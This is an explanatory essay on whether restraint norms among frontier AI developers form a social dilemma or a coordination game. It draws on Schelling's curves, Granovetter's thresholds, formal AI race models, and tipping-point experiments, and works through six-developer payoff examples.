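# AI restraint norms: coordination problem or social dilemma?

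## How to tell a coordination problem from a social dilemma

A restraint norm in artificial intelligence (AI) is a practice of holding back in developing or releasing AI systems. Others expect developers to follow it, even though developers give something up by doing so. Examples include pausing the training of a new model, withholding a finished model from the public, and admitting outside inspectors. The norm matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. They compete for the same customers, staff and investment, so a company that holds back alone may fall behind the rest.

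Whether a norm of AI restraint can spread without compulsion depends on how the benefit of restraint changes as more companies practise it. In game theory, a social dilemma is a situation in which each company does better without restraint, whatever the others do, yet all do worse if none show restraint than if all do. With two companies, this is the prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, each company prefers restraint only if enough others practise it, so restraint by all and restraint by none are both stable. An assurance game, or stag hunt, is a coordination game in which all companies prefer joint restraint but will practise it only if confident that others will too. In a partial-adoption game, restraint benefits a company while few others practise it but stops being beneficial as more join, so adoption stalls partway.

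The distinction affects whether a committed minority can bring everyone along. In a coordination game it sometimes can, because once enough companies adopt restraint, the rest do better by joining than by staying out. In a social dilemma, holdouts do better by staying out however many others join, and each new company that adopts restraint gives them another restrained rival to profit from.

A coordination problem and a social dilemma can look almost alike from outside. The philosopher Skyrms (2007) compares a stag hunt with a prisoner's dilemma. In both, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, and 1 for cooperating alone. The only difference is the payoff for defecting against someone who cooperates, which is 2 in the stag hunt and 4 in the prisoner's dilemma. An observer would therefore need to know that payoff to tell which game the players are in. Knowing that both prefer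 joint cooperation to joint defection, and that a lone cooperator fares worst, would not be enough, because both facts hold in either game.

Failure to cooperate does not show that a situation is a social dilemma, because it can also happen in a coordination problem. In the stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau, hunters can catch a deer only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives a hare a value of 3, a share of the deer 4, and a failed deer hunt 0. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt deer or hare expects 2 from hunting deer and 3 from hunting hare. Two such hunters will both hunt hare, even though neither would gain by abandoning a partner who hunts deer.

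A restraint norm also differs from a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives table settings and sign languages as examples of conventions, because once most people follow one, it is in each person's interest to follow it too. Conforming to a social norm is almost never in the individual's immediate interest, since someone who expects everybody else to cooperate may gain by cheating. Restraint in AI starts out as a social norm in this sense, and whether it can become a convention that companies follow purely out of self-interest is an open question.

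### Schelling's curves

Two-by-two tables stop being useful when there are more than two parties, because some of the others may restrain while the rest do not. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Schelling (1973) replaced the table with a graph. He treated the choice as either-or and assumed that payoffs depend only on how many others choose each option. Applied to restraint, the horizontal axis shows how many others restrain. One line shows the payoff from restraining at each count, and a second shows the payoff from not restraining. The vertical distance between the lines is the payoff gap, which is a developer's payoff from restraining minus its payoff from not restraining at a given count.

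If the payoff line for not restraining is higher however many parties restrain, and everyone would be better off with universal restraint than with none, the situation is a many-party prisoner's dilemma. If the restraint line starts lower and ends higher, there are two equilibria, meaning outcomes that no party would leave on its own. As Schelling describes it, parties can then stay stuck at the worse equilibrium until enough of them switch. The lines cross at the tipping point, the number of adopters beyond which restraint has the higher payoff and the rest adopt it in their own interest. If the restraint line starts higher and ends lower, adoption settles near the crossing, even though everyone would gain if more parties joined.

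The distance between the two lines, not their slope, distinguishes a dilemma from an assurance game. Both lines can rise to the right in either game, which means only that every developer benefits when a rival restrains. Within dilemmas, the gap can widen or narrow as more participants restrain or contribute. For Schelling's whalers, the temptation to defect grows with the number of restrained rivals, because an outsider can catch the whales the others spare. For shipowners who split the cost of a lighthouse, it shrinks, because each new contributor reduces the share the next one pays. A company that picks up the customers its cautious rivals turn away resembles the whaler, while companies sharing the expense of safety tests are closer to the shipowners.

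In Schelling's hockey helmet example, the kind of problem players face depends on why they go without helmets. In 1969, after a player suffered a serious head injury, Newsweek reported that most professionals still didn't wear them. One player called this foolish but said he went without because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Some players feared ridicule. Ridicule fades as helmets become common, so if a team feared nothing else, helmet use could sustain itself once enough players wore them. Others believed that a helmet made them play worse, however many opponents also wore one. If that handicap outweighs the added safety, players will go without helmets unless a rule requires them.

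Schelling thought the many-party dilemma was less special than its fame suggests. He thought the important distinction was between improvements that are self-enforcing once people reach or confidently expect them and improvements that are not. Communication may be enough for the first kind. The second kind requires coercion, an enforceable contract, a central decision, or some way to make each party's choice conditional on everybody else's.

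### Granovetter's thresholds

Schelling's basic model gives everyone identical payoffs, but real developers differ in wealth, in the customers they serve and in how much their staff care about safety. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) focuses on such differences. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the perceived benefits of acting begin to exceed the perceived drawbacks.

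His illustration is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One will riot unprompted, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person whose threshold is one is replaced by somebody whose threshold is two, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. A newspaper would describe a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the crowds differ only in that one person is slightly more cautious.

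To calculate how many people will riot, let F(x) be the share of people with thresholds at or below x, and r(t) the share who have rioted by time t. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25. When the thresholds were close to the average, no more than about six people rioted. Once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, nearly 100 did, even though the average hadn't changed. Macy and Evtushenko, who revisited the model, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average level of interest in collective action to its distribution.

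In a six-developer version of the model, each developer restrains once a certain number of others have. If those thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, all six end up restraining. If the second developer's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first restrains. A pledge that nobody copies is therefore weak evidence of a social dilemma, because one more willing developer might be enough to get the rest to follow.

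In a true social dilemma, no developer's decision to adopt restraint would give the others enough reason to follow. A developer's threshold is the number of others that must adopt restraint before restraint gives it the higher payoff. In a social dilemma, restraint gives the lower payoff however many others adopt it, so no developer has a threshold. Granovetter assigns a nominal threshold of 100% to people who would never join, and says that his model is of little interest where most thresholds are 0% or 100%, because behaviour then does not depend on what others do. The economists Heal and Kunreuther prove that a group can tip from an inefficient equilibrium to an efficient one when choices reinforce each other and there are several equilibria, one of them better for all. Their result does not apply to a social dilemma because universal restraint, though better for all, is not an equilibrium.

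### Six developers

Invented numbers make the differences easier to see. Six frontier developers each decide whether to restrain, and k is the number of other developers that do. A developer gets a payoff of 6 + 2k if it restrains and 10 + 2k if it does not. Payoffs are in arbitrary units and cover everything the company cares about, including profit and a lower chance of disaster. Each rival that restrains raises a developer's payoff by 2, whether or not that developer restrains, and restraining lowers its own payoff by 4.

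The payoff gap is thus −4 at every value of k. Each company gets 10 if none restrains itself and 16 if all six do, so all would prefer universal restraint to none. But no company has a reason to restrain itself first, and none has a reason to continue if all six are doing so, because a single defector would go from 16 to 20.

A coalition can still benefit its members even if some parties stay out. Schelling asked how large it must be for its members to do better than if nobody restrained. In this example, three members break even at 10 each, while four get 12 each and the two outsiders get 18 each. Any of the four could raise its own payoff from 12 to 16 by quitting, so the coalition needs a binding agreement. The outsiders have no incentive to join, since even if both did, their payoffs would fall from 18 to 16 each. Schelling noted more generally that a coalition can be so large that the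 remaining parties have no inducement to form their own.

The next table gives the payoff gap for this starting case and for four variations, each of which changes one thing.

| Number of others restraining (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| (a) Non-restrainers lose 1 per restraining rival | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| (b) Non-restrainers lose 0.5 per restraining rival | −4 | −3.5 | −3 | −2.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
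| (c) Restrainers get a flat reward of 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| (d) Restrainers get a reward of 6 − k | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

In variation (a), customers or staff might begin to shun companies that are out of step, and do so more as restraint becomes usual. The gap is k − 4, which is positive only when all five others restrain. Universal restraint is now stable, since a defector would drop from 16 to 15, but it is fragile. If one company leaves, the remaining five are indifferent between staying and leaving. If two leave, each of the remaining four would get 12 by staying and 13 by leaving, so the norm collapses. Establishing the norm is just as hard, because a company strictly prefers to join only when the other five already have, so a committed minority would not give the rest a reason to follow.

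Variation (b) halves the penalty. The gap still rises with every adopter, so a campaigner could truthfully say that each new signature makes the next one easier to get. But it rises only from −4 to −1.5, and because it stays negative, the situation remains a social dilemma. The lines would meet if the industry were larger. With the same payoffs and ten developers, the last one to decide would see nine others restraining and a gap of +0.5. Schelling calls this kind of dilemma a truncated dual equilibrium, meaning that it has too few participants to reach the point where restraint becomes the better choice. Adding companies helps only if the payoffs depend on the number of restrainers rather than their share of the industry.

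Variation (c) has a flat reward for restraint, perhaps a government contract open only to companies that restrain. The first company to restrain gets 11 instead of 10, and the gap stays at +1 however many others restrain. Every company therefore restrains without having to wait for the others, so there is no tipping.

Variation (d) is the easiest to misjudge, because a reputation for safety may be worth a lot to the only company that has it and little once every company does. With a reward of 6 − k, the gap is 2 − k. The first adopter gains 2, the second gains 1, the third is indifferent, and a fourth would lose by joining, so adoption stalls at two or three. All six companies would be better off under universal restraint, which gives each of them 17, while none gets more than 16 when adoption stalls. Anyone who judged by the first adopter's success would conclude that restraint is worthwhile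 for each company and wrongly expect the rest to follow.

For tipping to occur, the payoff gap must therefore rise with adoption and turn positive while some developers have yet to join. The exact numbers depend on treating the companies as interchangeable, which frontier developers are not. Schelling adjusts for this by counting a party with twice the influence and twice the sensitivity as two, so one dominant developer's decision could count as much as pledges from several smaller developers.

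### How a dilemma changes form

Changing the payoffs can turn a social dilemma into a coordination problem. The most direct way is a penalty on unrestrained companies that grows as more companies adopt restraint, as in variation (a). One restrained company can do little to five unrestrained ones, but five restrained companies can refuse to deal with the sixth. Treaties that restrict trade with non-members work the same way. In the six-developer example, the dilemma remains unless the penalty exceeds 0.8 per restraining rival, above which the last company prefers to join.

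Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms uses a dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. After each round there is a 0.6 probability of playing again. Players can either always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. Against a player who retaliates in this way, using the same strategy gives an expected total of 7.5, and always defecting gives 7. Against a player who always defects, the retaliating strategy gives 4 and always defecting gives 5. Each player therefore does best by matching the other's strategy, as in a stag hunt. With these payoffs, if the probability of playing again is below one half, always defecting is better against both strategies. A company that expects one decisive race, after which its rivals'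 goodwill will not matter, has little reason to fear retaliation.

Parties can also want to do their share if others do theirs. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, traces the distinction to the economist Amartya Sen, who in 1967 contrasted an "isolation paradox", the many-party dilemma, with an "assurance problem", in which each person prefers to cooperate provided that everyone else does. Hammond considers ways to turn the paradox into the assurance problem. People might feel a warm glow from contributing, or they might come to value the rule itself because it has been followed in the past. He doubts that the second will work in a large population, where one person barely affects the level of compliance, unless the payoff from cooperating jumps when everyone cooperates. This doubt applies less to six companies, because each makes up a sixth of the group.

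Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 1977 that prisoner's dilemmas generate the norms that solve them, backed by sanctions. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, sets out what this requires of people. They must know that the rule exists and applies to their situation, and they must prefer to follow it if enough others follow it and enough others expect them to, with or without the threat of a sanction. When those expectations hold, mutual cooperation becomes the best outcome, and exploiting a cooperator, the best outcome in the original dilemma, falls to third place. Otherwise, people go back to the original game and behave selfishly.

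This account does not explain how the expectations come about, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, goes further and argues that a traditional theory of rational choice cannot fully explain why norms motivate people. The account is also about individuals, so it is unclear whose preference counts when a company's founders sincerely want to do their share but its investors do not.

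None of these changes guarantees restraint, because they replace a dilemma with an assurance game, and assurance games often end badly. Skyrms found that when nearly everyone hunts hare, hunting hare is the best choice, so ordinary imitation and learning lead the group back to it. If hunters make occasional random errors, the group spends almost all its time hunting hare. He got a more hopeful result by letting hunters choose their partners. If they change partners faster than they change strategies, the deer hunters find one another and prosper, and the others start to copy them. Customers and staff who can move between AI companies might do some of this sorting of cooperators with cooperators.

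The value of information about what others are doing also depends on the game. Schelling gives the example of carrying a gun. A person may prefer to go unarmed if others do, but cannot tell whether they do when weapons are concealed. In variation (a), inspectors who can confirm that five rivals are restraining give the sixth a reason to join them. In the starting case, the same report gives the sixth no incentive to restrain, because the gap is −4 whether or not the rivals are actually restraining.

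### Questions for real cases

Nobody can observe a company's payoff curves directly. Four questions get at their shape.

A net gain for the early adopter points towards variation (c) or (d), while a net loss is consistent with both the dilemma and the assurance game. The right baseline is what the company would have earned at that moment without restraint, which is hard to establish. Its earnings before it adopted the practice are a poor substitute because, in the starting case, a lone restrainer's payoff rises from 6 to 14 as four others join, even though it would still do better by leaving.

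One test is whether the next adopter's gain rose with the number of adopters. If the gain stayed flat or fell, there was no tipping point. Several companies adopting a practice in quick succession does not show that the gain rose, because a shared shock can produce the same pattern. In an example Granovetter borrows from Max Weber, people who open their umbrellas together at the start of a shower are responding mostly to the rain rather than to one another. Similarly, an accident or a new law could make several developers tighten their rules in the same month. The order in which they moved, and the reasons they gave at the time, help to distinguish developers influencing one another from developers responding to the same event.

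The best single test of whether restraint had become self-enforcing is whether the practice survived a rival's defection. A norm kept up by a flat reward should survive any number of departures. In an assurance game, it may survive one and collapse after two. In a partial-adoption game, a departure makes restraint more attractive to the remaining companies, so another may adopt it in the defector's place. If rivals continue only because a law or contract binds them, the practice may still last, but because it is enforced.

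One test is whether a safety practice stayed expensive as it spread. Many practices become cheap as tools improve and suppliers appear, and a company may then adopt one regardless of what its rivals do. Universal adoption of a practice that costs almost nothing looks just like a norm that has tipped, where companies adopt because enough others have. But it is little evidence of whether the same companies would give up revenue or delay a model because others had done so.

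## What formal models of the AI race assume

Researchers have been modelling the race to build advanced AI since at least 2013. Some models produce a social dilemma and others an assurance game, mostly because the modellers start with different payoffs, especially for what the loser of the race gets and who suffers if the winner's system causes a disaster.

### Races in which nothing is worse than defeat

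*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level determines the chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner if a rival wins safely. At full enmity, a rival's safe win is therefore as bad for the team as a disaster.

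If the teams know one another's capabilities and enmity is total, the second team gains nothing from the leader's success, so it will drop nearly all its precautions if that lets it win. The leader's level of safety can then be no greater than its lead in capability, and two equally capable teams take no precautions. At half that enmity, the leader's level of safety can be up to twice its lead. According to *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams, extra enmity and extra information about rivals' capabilities can all increase the danger. In an assurance game, however, knowing whether rivals are holding back helps.

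*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets a prisoner's dilemma between states more directly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most human cognitive work. In this model, a state's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so extra capability helps by the same amount whatever the rival does. The formula omits the risk that the AI drifts from its makers' intentions, on the grounds that states fear domination now more than drift later. Because the formula leaves out this risk, racing is bound to be each state's best choice.

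### When companies have reason to cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, took a more general approach in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They asked when a company would invest in safety on the understanding that others would too. Let p be the probability a company assigns to its rival cooperating. The company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects against a cooperator, and d if both defect. It should cooperate if pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. Cooperation becomes more attractive as a and b rise and as c and d fall.

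More trust (a higher p) usually helps too, but its effect depends on the game. With the payoffs from Skyrms's stag hunt, cooperation is the better choice once p passes one half. With the payoffs from his prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better by 1 at every value of p, so no amount of trust makes cooperation the better choice. Askell and colleagues also mention anti-coordination games, in which each party wants to do the opposite of the other, so greater trust makes cooperation less attractive.

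Their term "collective action problem" covers both dilemmas and assurance games such as the stag hunt, because it requires only that companies prefer to defect given what they expect of others. But they note that the stag hunt is easier to solve. Any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse doesn't hold.

They also do not assume that there is a race. Being first may be worth little if latecomers can copy the leader's research, which would give companies less reason to cut corners. They suggest that liability, regulation and customers' choices have kept safety above a minimum level in industries such as pharmaceuticals. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, partly because customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is.

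### Safe and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers over many rounds. In each round, the developers split a market worth b in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays c for precautions and works at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and works at speed s. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, two safe developers get 1 each and two unsafe ones get 2 each. If only one is safe, it gets 0.6 and the other gets 2.4.

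A developer's payoff is 1.4 higher if it works unsafely, whether its rival is safe or unsafe. Both developers also do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so a single round is what game theorists call a deadlock, not a social dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) makes this point about the same payoffs. Developers in a deadlock have no reason to want an agreement, even if the public would benefit from one.

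Han and colleagues add a probability p that unsafe work is detected. A developer that is caught earns nothing that round, and its rival takes the whole market unless the rival is also caught. An unsafe developer facing a safe one expects to earn 2.4(1 − p), and the safe one expects to earn 0.6 + 2.4p. Two unsafe developers expect to earn 2(1 − p²) each. The last two columns of the table give the payoff gap for safe work.

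| Chance of exposure | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe, facing safe | Safe, facing unsafe | Gap if rival is safe | Gap if rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.68 | 1.32 | −0.68 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 1.16 | 0.84 | 2.16 | +0.16 | +1.01 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 2.52 | +0.52 | +1.8 |

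Below an exposure probability of about 0.43, unsafe work is the best reply to either kind of rival. Between 0.43 and 0.58, safe work is the best reply to an unsafe rival, but unsafe work is still the best reply to a safe one. In this partial-adoption game, if many developers met in random pairs and the probability of exposure were 0.5, safe work would spread to 60% of them and then stall. Above 0.58, safe work is the best reply to either kind of rival, but two unsafe developers would still earn more than two safe ones until the probability reaches 0.71. Between 0.58 and 0.71, self-interest therefore leads both developers to work safely, even though they would earn more if both worked unsafely.

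Exposure alone never produces a tipping point in this model. Whatever the cost of safety or the advantage in speed, the gap is always larger against an unsafe rival than against a safe one, by p²b/2. The market has a fixed size and customers who abandon an exposed developer go to its rival, so being safe is worth more when the rival is unsafe. This holds even if safe developers are better at exposing their rivals. A reputation for safety that wins customers from careless competitors therefore works like the shrinking reward in the six-developer example.

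#### The prize at the end

A large prize for finishing first changes the structure of the game. Han and colleagues set the prize at 10,000 for completing 100 rounds of work, and give an unsafe developer a probability r of suffering a setback and losing everything. Ignoring the chance that unsafe developers are found out, two safe developers each average 51 per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one averages 152.4(1 − r), while the safe one averages only 0.6. Two unsafe developers each average 77(1 − r).

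If the risk r is below about a third, the developers are in a deadlock. Between one third and two thirds, they are in a social dilemma. At r = 0.5, an unsafe developer gets a payoff of 76.2 against a safe rival, more than the 51 from joint safety, but two unsafe developers get only 38.5 each. Above two thirds, the race becomes an assurance game, because a developer whose rival is safe does better by staying safe too. If developers meet at random, the share who must work safely before safety becomes the better choice falls from 81% at r = 0.7 to 17% at r = 0.9.

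The paper's "dilemma zone" runs from 0.33 to 0.78. It covers every case in which developers would all do better by working safely, but end up working unsafely because they imitate their most successful peers. Above two thirds, it is an assurance game, in which temporary pressure from a regulator could be enough to make safe work last. Below that, developers would go back to unsafe work as soon as enforcement stopped.

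More competitors make the problem harder. With five teams, the zone extends to 0.94. Joint safety becomes stable at about 0.87, but a single unsafe team still takes the prize from the safe ones. A team therefore has reason to be safe only if the other four already are, and a committed minority could not start a cascade. The six-developer example was similar, since only the last company gained by joining.

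The assurance game also assumes that a safe developer does not win the prize when its unsafe, leading rival suffers a setback. If the survivor does collect the prize, then, ignoring the small per-round market, unsafe work is best below a setback risk of about 0.54, adoption is partial from there to 0.67, and safe work is best above that. The tipping point disappears, as it did with exposure, because the careful developer gains from the careless one's loss.

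Han and colleagues conclude that when a race is so long that the prize hardly matters, regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking, because safety precautions reduce welfare. But they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out benefits and harms to everyone else.

### A disaster that both sides share

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to develop AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from one half to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophic risk. The size of c determines which kind of game the countries are playing.

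Accelerating against a baseline rival brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c and a coordination game if it is smaller. Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, so the gain is 16 and both countries get 60 if neither accelerates. With c = 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 66, so it has an incentive to race. With c = 20, it gets only 56, so it will hold back if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will too. It needs that much confidence because holding back against a rival that accelerates lowers its payoff by 16 and prevents nothing.

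The report's title therefore describes only half of its result. The other half, the coordination game, assumes that one country accelerating is enough to cause the whole danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two might be more dangerous than one. If each country that accelerated added its own harm of 20, holding back would leave a country 4 better off whatever its rival did. If each added 10, holding back would leave it 6 worse off, so neither case has a tipping point. Harms that add up model by model, such as fraud, may fit this additive version better, while a single uncontrollable system would fit the original.

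The researcher Katja Grace has long objected to comparing AI development to an arms race. In an ordinary arms race one side can pull ahead and win, but Grace (2023) argued in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that the AI itself might win an AI race. Grace (2026) wrote in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is then not clearly good even for selfish reasons. In a related argument about states, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions which might lead the United States to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. They call the situation a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

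*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that credits Grace, turns the objection into a small model. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. The winner of a race gains W and the loser loses W, unless the winner loses control, in which case both lose D. Let q be the probability of losing control. Building against a rival that has paused has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q exceeds W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, the threshold is 10%. Above the threshold, the race is an assurance game, because each side wants to build if the other does but not if the other pauses.

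### Replies to the argument

One reply is that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they see guaranteed defeat as worse. *Nuclear fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes this as the logic of a "suicide region". But the fear of defeat gives a state a reason to race only if its rival is already racing. In the forum post's model, making defeat worse never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

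The worse it is to lose the race, the harder it is to get both sides to pause in an assurance game. Suppose racing carries a 20% risk of doom, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause when it thinks the other is more than 44% likely to do so. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the figure rises to 62%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who dispute that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, add in *Against racing to AGI* that racing itself makes opponents more likely to race, which would make each side less confident that the other will pause.

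Disagreement about the size of the risk is a more serious problem. If the threshold is still 10%, and one developer puts the risk at 20% and another at 5%, the second will build whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, will build too. With six developers, one optimist may be enough to start the race. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger identically, and list differing perceptions among the limits of their model. Askell and colleagues warn that when some companies underestimate the risk, cautious ones come to doubt that others will reciprocate.

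The argument also assumes that the racers bear the harm. They would in the case of human extinction, but a company can ignore much of the damage from lesser disasters. Askell and colleagues note that the harm may fall on third parties or exceed what a company or its insurer could pay. If a company would lose no more from the worst failure than it would gain from winning, the threshold rises from 10% to 50%. And if second place is still a good business and the risk to the companies themselves is low enough, the result is a deadlock, in which they would rather all race than all pause. More trust between the companies would not help the public in that case, so outsiders would have to change the payoffs, for instance through liability.

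### Assurance games from 2026

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence. It assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. A pausing state can still win, but is less likely to. For equally capable rivals in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas give an assurance game when the harm from losing control would be between about 1.6 and 8.9 times the benefit of a safe win. Below that range both states race, and above it each pauses even if the other does not.

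Unequal capabilities make the outcome less predictable. With a modest lead (0.1 on the model's scale), the range shrinks to between 2.8 and 4.3. Above 4.3, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. But if the lead is twice as large, then between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A leader's pause can therefore lead its rival to pause or to race, depending on how far behind the rival is and how much the rival fears catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues think this fear is growing, though their evidence is mainly opinion polls, open letters and government summits. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

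The second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes two firms that care only about profit and can change their speed at any time. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means that the firms advance together no faster than safety research does.

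The result depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarises the danger of racing from the safety limit. Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable. Between that cutoff and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still stable but racing by both firms is not. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard in the paper's example is 0.9. Pacing together from the safety limit is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing together is worth 0.34, but a small leader facing a rival that always races would lose slightly by slowing down until the rival caught up. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which favours pacing.

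At the lower cutoff, the firms themselves earn as much from pacing together as from racing together. So when pacing cannot last, it is because both firms prefer to race. As long as each firm can see the other's progress immediately, the choice between racing and pacing is a deadlock at low risk and an assurance game at intermediate risk, but never a social dilemma.

### Punishment and secrecy

In the intermediate range, the threat of a race is enough to sustain pacing. Both firms pace until one speeds up, and then both race permanently. Abraham and colleagues study a similar threat between countries, but in their model the arrival of AGI ends the game. The threat then works only if the countries expect to keep competing for long enough before AGI arrives, and if developing cautiously during that time leaves them better off than a mutual race.

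Han and colleagues find the same weakness in a lasting penalty, where a developer caught in a violation loses its market for many rounds. The penalty does not change the outcome of a short race, because the prize is worth far more than the lost sales. It works in a long race, where it is as effective as catching every violation.

A binding agreement with fines would do better in theory. In Han and colleagues' short race with a setback risk of 0.5, an unsafe developer gains 25.2 per round by exploiting a safe one, so a fine larger than that would remove the temptation. If the agreement took effect only once both developers had signed, a developer that signed would be no worse off if its rival refused, and would get 51 instead of 38.5 if its rival signed too. Such a conditional commitment turns a social dilemma into a choice on which both can agree. But it needs someone able to detect a breach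 and collect the fine, even from a company that has just won the race.

Fudenberg and Koh argue that if a firm's rival sees its models only on release, the firm can race in secret and build a lead that it keeps after the rival responds. At intermediate risk, pacing survives only if the delay in detection is short enough. If the delay is longer, both firms would still earn more by pacing together, but each gains by cheating, so the assurance game becomes a social dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, could shorten the delay. They name the evaluation group METR as a possible example. Such inspectors would not help at low risk, where the firms would rather race even with perfect information.

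## Experiments on tipping and on racing

Researchers can use a formal model to show that a group would gain by switching to restraint, but they have to observe people to learn whether they then switch. In an experiment, the researchers set the payoffs, so they know which game the participants are playing.

### Overturning a naming convention

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed them a face, and each typed a name for it. Players saw only their own choice and their partner's. Each gained 10 cents for a match and lost 10 cents for a mismatch (supplementary materials). Every group soon settled on one name.

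Confederates of the experimenters then started typing a different name and kept typing it until the game ended. In the five groups where they made up 21% of the members or fewer, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the final round. In the other five groups, they made up 25% to 31%, and most of the other participants adopted the new name. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and only the group with the extra confederate switched to the new name.

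The new name earns more than the old one only when more than half of the others use it. If a share x of them do, the difference is 40x − 20 cents per round. A minority of 25% was enough to tip the group because people judged what was common from their recent partners. Someone who happened to meet several confederates in a row might switch, which made the next person more likely to switch too. In simulations, the minority needed was about 24% when people went by the last 12 names they had met, and 40% when they went by the last 100.

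Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. One reason not to apply it to AI restraint is that participants in their experiment were paid only for matching their partner, and neither name was better or more expensive to use than the other. If the new name had cost an extra 10 cents per use, it would have been the better choice only when more than 75% of the others used it, and at an extra cost of more than 20 cents it would never have been the better choice, however large the committed minority. The experimenters also supplied the committed minority, whereas a company that restrains itself while its rivals do not has to bear the cost itself.

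### When groups stay stuck

Groups can also keep a practice that all their members would be better off abandoning. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied 1,020 students in 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each period, students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first, everyone earned more from blue. The rewards then changed for one student after another, at random times, until everyone earned more from green. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was highest for students whose colour few others had chosen, so the first to switch paid the most.

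Once everyone prefers green, it becomes the better choice when the share of others choosing it passes 0.5 − 0.5b/p, where b is the extra reward for choosing the preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty. In the basic version this tipping point was 43%, and none of the six groups switched to green. A higher reward lowered it to 30%, and all six groups switched. A lower penalty lowered it to 23%, and five of six switched.

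In Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, groups with a 43% tipping point failed to change, even though the new name in Centola and colleagues' experiment had to reach 50% before it paid better. Andreoni and colleagues planted no confederates, so change depended on students who were willing to take early losses. Even in groups that did change, most of the students who switched early would have earned more if everyone had kept choosing blue. These early switchers tended to be more tolerant of risk and less inclined to conform.

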